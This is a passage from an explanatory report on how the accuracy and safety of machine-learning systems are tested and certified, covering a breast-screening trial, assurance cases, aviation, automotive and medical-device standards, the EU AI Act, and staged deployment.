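where P(x) is the share of type x in the test and Q(x) its share in use. This is the share of cases that would have to change type to turn one mix into the other. Suppose a program is 97% accurate, and a new scanner, absent from the test, produces 10% of a hospital's images. If the program performs as before on the other 90%, its overall accuracy must lie between 87.3% and 97.3%.

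Reweighting old results to match a new mix of cases doesn't help when the error rates for each type of case also change. If one hospital orders antibiotics at the first sign of fever and another waits for test results, an antibiotic order is stronger evidence of infection at the second hospital. A system tested at the first hospital therefore needs to be checked against outcomes for the second hospital's own patients.

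### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two models with the same test score can also behave differently in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) attribute this to underspecification, which means that many different models do equally well on the training data and the test.

They illustrate it with a simple model of an epidemic. If each infected person infects β others per day at the start and stays infectious for D days on average, early infections grow in proportion to

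exp((β − 1/D) · t)

Early case counts determine only the difference β − 1/D. For example, β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.25 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak, 1 − (1 + ln R)/R with R = βD, is 15% for the first pair and 48% for the second.

D'Amour and colleagues trained several neural networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks performed almost equally on ordinary held-out photographs, so that test gave no reason to prefer one over another. Their performance differed more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

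In the ImageNet replication, models kept almost the same ranking on new photographs collected from the same website by the same procedure. This does not show that the ranking would hold with a new camera, which changes features that the original test never varied. A developer who expects such a change should test the exact trained network under the new conditions, and repeat the test after retraining.

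### A randomised trial of breast screening

Unlike validation of a system's predictions, a trial measures what happens to people when staff use the system. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening supported by a program called Transpara. The program scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest.

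The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening has missed them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

| | With the program | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
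| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to judge the new method no worse if the upper limit stayed below 1.20, and it did. The trial did not show that the program reduces interval cancers, because the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%. The result is still valuable because the program cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

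Part of the higher sensitivity may come from finding cancers that would never have caused harm, since these also count as detected. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.0 without it. The program's group also had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, giving a sensitivity of 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. It had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 than the other group but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The European panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes.

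The MASAI result is also specific to the software version used, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers detected at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both. The newer version may well be better, but it would send a different set of scans to two radiologists, and MASAI didn't test that.

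### Why accuracy does not predict the effect of use

The effect of a program depends on what people do with its output. Suppose a radiologist alone finds 74% of cancers, a program finds 90%, and their errors are independent. Let a be the share of the program's correct flags that the radiologist accepts for cancers they would have missed, and d the share of their own correct findings that they drop when the program disagrees. Together they find

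0.74 · (1 − 0.10d) + 0.26 · 0.90a

| What the radiologist does | a | d | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the program | 0 | 0 | 74% |
| Accepts every flag and keeps their own findings | 1 | 0 | 97% |
| Always follows the program | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Accepts one flag in ten, but drops half of the findings the program disputes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 73% |

The program's accuracy is the same in every row. In the last row, using it does slightly more harm than good. The second row looks best, but accepting every flag would also increase false alarms.

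*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 1,298 people in the UK were given descriptions of medical problems and asked to identify possible conditions and decide what care to seek. Some could consult a language model, while a control group used whatever sources they liked. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and were no better than the control group at either task.

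Part of the problem was that users left out important details and didn't always recognise the right suggestion among several. The models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher score on the test without users would not show that they do.

Trials have found benefits mainly where the program performs a narrow task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI assistance for clinicians, finds the strongest evidence in breast screening and colonoscopy, where programs mark suspicious areas in an image.

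### What each design can detect

Apart from chance differences, random assignment balances the groups on every factor, including those nobody thought to measure, whereas a benchmark can adjust only for differences recorded in its data. The table compares the designs. The two comparisons assume an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level.

| Study | What it controls for | What it can detect |
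|---|---|---|
| Michigan's test of the first sepsis model | Overfitting to the developer's patients | AUROC to within about 0.01 |
| Waymo's benchmark comparison | County, road type and location | A fall of about 35% in serious crashes or 9% in injury crashes |
| MASAI | All differences between the groups except chance | A fall of about 37% in interval cancers |

The 9% figure accounts only for chance. Waymo's result changes by eight percentage points depending on whether it is corrected for unreported human injuries, so a real difference of 9% could not be distinguished from a reporting problem. Chance is the main limit on MASAI, where confirming a reduction in interval cancers of the size observed would take about 590,000 women in each group.

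Field data are better than trials for rare harms. If a harm never occurred among the 53,000 women in the program's group in MASAI, then by the zero-failure rule, its rate would be below about one in 18,000, with 95% confidence. For a kind of crash that never occurred in Waymo's 271 million miles, the bound would be one per 90 million miles. Both bounds hold only if people notice and record the harm when it occurs, which didn't reliably happen when cars passed school buses.

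A taxi company with both driverless cars and human drivers could combine the two approaches by assigning ride requests at random. This would balance time of day, weather and route between the two groups, which Waymo's benchmark only partly accounts for. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, detecting a 50% reduction would take about 224 million miles in each group. Detecting the same reduction in deaths, at the average US rate, would take about 4.3 billion miles in each group.

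## What standards and regulators accept as enough evidence

An accuracy figure alone rarely gives a hospital, an aircraft maker or a regulator enough evidence to accept a learning system. For example, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must also find a model's limits and show that the system stays safe when sensors degrade or inputs are invalid. Regulators usually want a hazard analysis, records of how developers built the system, and a plan for what happens after release. An assurance case is a way to bring this evidence together.

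### How an assurance case works

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual form, which divides the main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

Suppose a clinic wants to let DAIRET, the program from the Lodi study, clear patients without a specialist looking at their photographs. The main claim might be that for every 1,000 people screened, the program will clear at most three who have referable disease. The clinic could support this by multiplying the share of patients with referable disease (2.4%) by the share of those cases the program misses (12%), which gives 2.9 per 1,000.

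| Smaller claim | Evidence | Objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The program misses at most 12% of referable cases | It flagged all 25 in Lodi | One of the 15 cleared patients without a complete specialist's report had referable disease |
| At most 2.4% of the clinic's patients have referable disease | Last year's patient records | The clinic is about to invite people whom nobody has examined for years |
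| The program works as well on the clinic's photographs | A test on 200 photographs from its camera | The test left out patients with cataracts, which blur the photographs |
| The clinic will run the version tested in Lodi | A contract that forbids unannounced updates | The camera's maker changes how the camera processes images |

Engineers call such objections defeaters. The first would mean one miss among the 26 cases, which raises the upper bound on the miss rate to about 17% and the result to about 4 per 1,000, so the evidence would no longer support the main claim. The effect of the cataract objection can't be calculated this way, so the clinic has to test the system on photographs from patients with cataracts or send all those patients to a specialist.

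Looking for defeaters matters because the people who write the argument usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

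### Aviation: numbers for hardware, process for software

Aviation regulators limit how often an aircraft function may fail, based on the harm the failure would cause. A failure that slightly increases the crew's workload may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours, while one that would cause a catastrophic crash is usually limited to once in a billion. Engineers divide these limits among the parts of the system, but according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), they have done this only for hardware.

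Software gets a development assurance level instead. The more severe the effects of a failure, the more thoroughly the developer has to specify, review and test the program. The level doesn't include a failure probability, which nobody could check because testing can't establish rates near 10⁻⁹.

Leaving software out of risk calculations can mislead engineers about which parts of a system cause the most risk. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, imagines a system that fails if a part C fails or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and the backup 10⁻². Engineers commonly enter an implausibly low rate for the program, such as 10⁻³¹, and C then seems to cause nearly all the risk. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the program and its backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times that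 of C, so they need improving more than C does.

Ashmore argues that engineers can sometimes measure a program's reliability directly. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 2²⁷ possible inputs, about 134 million. At the speed Ashmore reports, a 32-core computer could test them all in under four hours. Many programs are too large to test this way, so Ashmore thinks standards are unlikely to require measured reliability figures.

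A network that reads camera images is far too large to test exhaustively, and it also fits the process rules badly. Nobody writes its individual decisions, so a reviewer can't trace them to requirements line by line. Its developer can follow every step of a good process and still produce a network that misreads one image in ten. Pai therefore expects regulators to require a numerical target for learned components as well as an assurance level.

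### From a safety target to a miss rate

Pai derives such a target for a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign:

1. Pilots look for the signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. The analysis of the whole system gives the learned component a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. Allowing for an average of two signs per flight reduces this to 2 × 10⁻⁴.
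3. The network examines 12 images during each approach, and the component reports a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more.
4. If misses are independent and each has probability q, the component fails with probability Σ C(12, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, where i runs from 7 to 12. This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when q is 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁵.
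5. The test must be large enough to distinguish 0.1 from 0.124. Pai allows an error of half the gap, 0.012, with a 0.1% risk of exceeding it. By Hoeffding's bound, that takes 26,393 independent images.

A limit of one failure in 5,000 thus becomes a miss rate of one image in ten, which a developer can measure in an ordinary test.

The assumption that misses are independent is weak, because the 12 images show the same sign seconds apart. Suppose low sun affects 1% of approaches, and the network then misses the sign in 60% of images, compared with 9.5% otherwise. Its average miss rate is still 10%, as required. But it misses seven or more images on two thirds of the low-sun approaches, so the component fails on about 0.67% of all approaches, which is 33 times the limit.

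Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but defends assuming independence for setting requirements, though not for checking them, which requires realistic, correlated data. The low-sun example shows that the check must count failed approaches as well as missed images. By the zero-failure rule, confirming a failure rate of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per approach at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 approaches without a failure. That is feasible here only because a pilot is watching for the same sign. If the system braked the aircraft by itself, a failure could be more serious and the limit much lower.

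### Aviation's unfinished rules

In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. The comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September the agency had not yet published its replies, and that a second proposal would follow with requirements for particular parts of aviation.

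The agency's technical guidance is also still changing. The latest draft, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August, adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also extends the guidance from AI that assists people or works with them to "advanced automation", where the person in charge may be remote or absent.

Industry is preparing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft. In August 2025, SAE International (2025) was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE has since listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

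Regulators can assess a product before the general rules are ready. AIN's *situational intelligence certifiable ai empowering pilots* (2025) reports that Daedalean had completed two of four audits with EASA and its US counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for a camera system that spots other aircraft. The company expected approval by the end of 2025. The system is meant to meet assurance level C, the middle of five levels, so approval would set little precedent for a network that flies the aircraft.

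### Road vehicles: four standards for different dangers

A car can injure someone because a part breaks, or because every part works as designed and the design can't cope with the situation. Carmakers use different standards for these dangers:

| Standard | Danger it addresses | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition 2018) | Malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug | Hazard ratings, failure-rate targets for hardware and a controlled process for software |
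| ISO 21448 (2022) | Limits of a system that is working as designed | Analysis of conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, and tests that look for unknown ones |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors in AI components | Safety requirements for data and models, and an assurance argument |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | Any danger from an autonomous product as a whole | A safety case and continued monitoring |

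A network can miss a pedestrian in fog without any malfunction as ISO 26262 defines it. ISO 21448 covers this case and requires the developer to define and justify acceptance criteria, such as a maximum rate of harmful events, but doesn't supply the numbers. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to learned components and also leaves the developer to justify how accurate a pedestrian detector has to be.

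UL 4600 has no pass mark for accuracy either. It relies on the safety case, which includes measurements called safety performance indicators. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, explain that each indicator belongs to a claim and has a threshold, and that crossing the threshold counts as evidence against the claim. For example, a rise in missed cones past the threshold could prompt a review of the safety argument for a car's roadworks detector before anyone is hurt.

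All four standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts the FAA, which usually takes part early in development, with the road safety regulator NHTSA, which more often gets involved near the end. The Waymo recalls fit that pattern because they addressed faults that had appeared on public roads.

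### Medical devices: comparison with an earlier product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI-based devices through the 510(k) route. The developer must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, meaning about as safe and effective for the same purpose. Devices without a suitable predecessor take other routes, and the riskiest need more extensive clinical evidence.

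The 510(k) route compares a new device with a predecessor, so it has no single accuracy threshold for, say, all programs that read chest scans. This comparison is practical, but small losses can add up. Suppose reviewers accept five devices in a row, each two percentage points less sensitive than the one before. The fifth would be ten points less sensitive than the original predecessor, although no single loss looked important.

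Clearance also doesn't mean that anyone has tested the program's effect on patients. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices cleared from 2015 to 2020. The summaries for 126 of them described only retrospective studies, which run a program on old records and so can measure its accuracy but not what doctors do with its output. The summaries may leave out evidence that the FDA saw, and the review predates most of today's devices.

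Medical programs often advise a doctor, who remains responsible for the patient. The National Academies' committee considers this generally inconsistent with safety-critical engineering, where the developer should show that a system is safe before deployment, without relying on a person to catch its errors. The objection is strongest where doctors tend to follow the program. A doctor who checks the program's output independently, as a second reader of a breast scan does, is a real safeguard, but the effectiveness of that safeguard has to be measured in a trial.

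### Changes agreed in advance

Evidence gathered on one version of a system may not apply after an update. According to the National Academies, most safety standards and regulations require manufacturers to control versions, test changes and recertify the system. Aviation developers limit the problem by freezing the software. Bas Gouverneur told Scerri that Daedalean verifies its algorithm on separate data and then locks it, so the system can't learn in flight. The company can later load an improved algorithm into aircraft as a periodic update.

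The FDA allows a more flexible approach called a predetermined change control plan. Before release, the developer describes the planned changes, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission. A plan for an eye-screening program might allow retraining on photographs from a new camera if the lower confidence bound for sensitivity, measured on at least 300 fresh referable cases, is above 85%. A change that lets the program diagnose another disease would fall outside the plan.

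Such a plan needs to account for repeated testing. Suppose the developer retrains the program every month, no version is good enough, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one version passes within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Reusing the same test cases adds the selection problem that affects public benchmarks. Using fresh cases and requiring a higher confidence level for frequent updates would reduce both risks.

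The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. Changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as a "substantial modification", so they don't require a new assessment.

### The duty to declare accuracy

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their lifetime. The provider must declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum, because a level that suits one use may be dangerous in another.

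A declared accuracy figure helps buyers only if it comes with the population, the definition of failure and the other parts of the claim. Technical standards that support the Act may require these details, as the TRIPOD+AI checklist does for medical studies.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

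General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, don't fit rules that start from an intended use. One model may draft emails, write code and answer medical questions, so it has no single operational profile or reliability. The AI Act gives providers of these models separate duties, mainly documentation, and requires additional testing and risk reduction for the most capable models. It doesn't require them to declare an accuracy level. A company that builds a high-risk product on such a model still has to support the claims for that product. The National Academies' committee warns that existing safety methods may not be adequate for generative models, though they are considered adequate for some kinds of machine learning.

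### The gap between machine learning and safety engineering

The committee attributes part of the difficulty to differences in what developers and safety engineers accept as evidence. Developers of new machine-learning products often release them and assume they work until failures appear, and customers in lower-risk fields accept demonstrations or testimonials as reasons to trust a product. Safety engineers start from the possible harm and expect evidence before deployment. A team can therefore achieve an excellent benchmark score without having listed the failures that would injure someone.

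The committee found that governments had made meaningful progress on guidance, but that guidance alone can't meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems. It called for new standards, regulations and testing methods, and for cross-sector AI standards to be harmonised with each sector's safety standards. It also wanted regulators to rely less on investigating accidents and more on manufacturers showing in advance that their systems are sufficiently safe.

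These conclusions come from an expert committee, which did not test whether early approval prevents more harm than later enforcement. Comparing accident rates for aircraft and cars would not settle the question, because the rules for them differ in too many other ways.

### Putting a number on an assurance case

An assurance case ends in a judgement, and several research groups have tried to calculate how confident the assessor should be. Herd and Heinemann use subjective logic, which divides an assessor's opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations in favour and s against,

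belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The three always add up to 1. With no observations the opinion is all uncertainty, and each new observation reduces it.

Herd and Heinemann give the example of a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The uncertainty depends only on the number of cones, so it would be just as small if all the photographs came from one motorway on one afternoon. Herd and Heinemann therefore add further uncertainty by judgement, to allow for doubts about the quality of the data.

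A deeper problem is that the formula does not account for the detection rate a claim requires. The textbook 95% interval for the share of cones detected is 94.8% to 96.5%. This is strong evidence for the claim that the network finds at least 90% of cones and against the claim that it finds at least 97%. The formula gives both claims a belief of 0.9558, because it treats the share of cones detected as the degree of belief in the claim.

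The method then updates the opinion while the system runs. Herd and Heinemann divide simulated driving into windows of ten frames, and count a violation when the network misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. Belief rises slowly over windows without violations and falls at once after a violation. If one violation in ten frames moved a twelfth of the belief to disbelief, belief would fall from 0.96 to about 0.88. Simply adding the new counts would change belief by 0.0002.

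The strong reaction is deliberate and makes sense for an alarm, but it means the result is no longer a probability that anyone could check against frequencies. A real car would also need another way to detect that it had missed a cone, because it wouldn't have the simulator's record of where every cone is.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply subjective logic separately to each driving situation. They tested a network that detects people in photographs taken from cars:

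| Situation | People present | Detected | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall figure does not show the poor result in foggy conditions. Herd and colleagues suggest collecting such data in "shadow mode", where the network runs in a car without controlling it.

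The table is useful mostly because it separates the situations. For five detections out of 22, an exact 95% interval is about 8% to 45%, which alone shows that detection is weak and data are scarce. For rarer situations, the method's estimate depends heavily on its starting assumption. The data contained one truck in fog at night, and the network missed it, but the estimated detection rate is 33% because the calculation starts from 50%.

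Herd and colleagues list other limits. The method gives a missed pedestrian in front of the car the same weight as one far away, and it doesn't discount old results when performance changes. The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added, and ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations. No calculation over a list of situations can include one that nobody thought of.

In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed the proposed techniques for quantifying confidence and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually presented an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a historical study. Graydon and Holloway constructed cases in which the techniques gave implausible answers, and concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical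 system.

Confidence in a claim can depend heavily on how the doubts about its supporting claims are related, and assessors rarely have data on this. Suppose a main claim needs ten smaller claims to be true, and an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the main claim is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If all ten doubts come from one source, such as an unrepresentative dataset, so that the smaller claims are either all true or all false, confidence is 95%. If at most one of the smaller claims can be false, confidence is 50%.

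The newer methods make uncertainty more visible, but two demonstrations on a cone detector and a set of photographs don't meet Graydon and Holloway's demand for validation. Researchers could meet it by scoring old assurance cases without knowing how the systems turned out, then checking whether the systems with high-scoring cases had fewer failures. Until then, the methods' scores are better suited to finding the weakest part of an argument than to deciding whether to approve a system.

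### How safe is safe enough

Even if regulators knew a system's failure rate exactly, they would still have to decide what rate to accept. For road vehicles, the most familiar standard is a comparison with human drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than a comparison with all drivers, such as Waymo's benchmark, but harder to test without mileage figures for careful drivers alone.

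The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles mention an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At 25 miles per hour, the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the EU figure is almost three times as strict. Confirming it would take 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued in 2017 for releasing self-driving cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths a year in a region. Replacing them with cars that are 10% safer would prevent 10 deaths a year, so waiting five years for better cars would mean 50 more deaths. The argument assumes that the cars really are 10% safer, that early release doesn't slow later improvement, and that the crashes they cause don't turn the public against them.

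A larger margin makes the first assumption easier to check. Showing that a car has a lower death rate takes about 11 billion miles of driving if it is truly 20% safer, but about 1.1 billion if it is 50% safer. A margin also allows for errors in the benchmark. Waymo's injury result, for example, changes by eight percentage points with the correction for unreported crashes. The case for a margin is therefore strongest when evidence is weak. When there is good evidence of a small improvement, requiring a large one could lead to more deaths.

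British safety law instead requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". An organisation must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A self-driving car could be twice as safe as human drivers and still fail this test if a cheap software change would prevent further deaths. Ashmore points out that the test also requires engineers to know which parts cause most of the risk, and that an invented failure rate for software can lead them to work on the wrong part.

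The two tests can be used together. Comparison with people shows whether replacing them would do harm on average, and the British test requires a developer to do more than pass that comparison. Neither test provides a rule for judging a system that reduces total injuries but creates a new danger for a particular group, such as children getting off a school bus.

### Starting small when evidence is missing

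Some evidence can come only from use, so regulators and developers often release a system in stages. It may first run in shadow mode, then with a person ready to take over, then alone in a limited area. Zhao, Banks and colleagues describe a similar practice for critical systems, in which the operator accepts the remaining risk, restricts use to keep that risk small, and relaxes the restrictions as confidence grows.

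The restrictions limit the harm from a mistaken judgement. In a month, Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would have 0.02 deaths on average at the human rate, and about 0.2 if the system were ten times as dangerous. The same month would provide evidence about less serious events. If the fleet had no reportable crashes, that would show, at 95% confidence, that its crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

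A month of driving in sunny suburbs doesn't justify a move to snowy city streets, so each stage needs its own tests and its own limit on exposure. Before each stage begins, developers should also set the conditions for expanding, pausing and withdrawing the system. Otherwise a company under commercial pressure can explain away each bad result.

Staged release also exposes people to risk who haven't agreed to take part, including pedestrians and other drivers. The National Academies' committee proposes a review board like those for research on human subjects. The board would examine the plan before the first stage, check that the team had analysed the risks and put safeguards in place, and review the plan again as the deployment grew.
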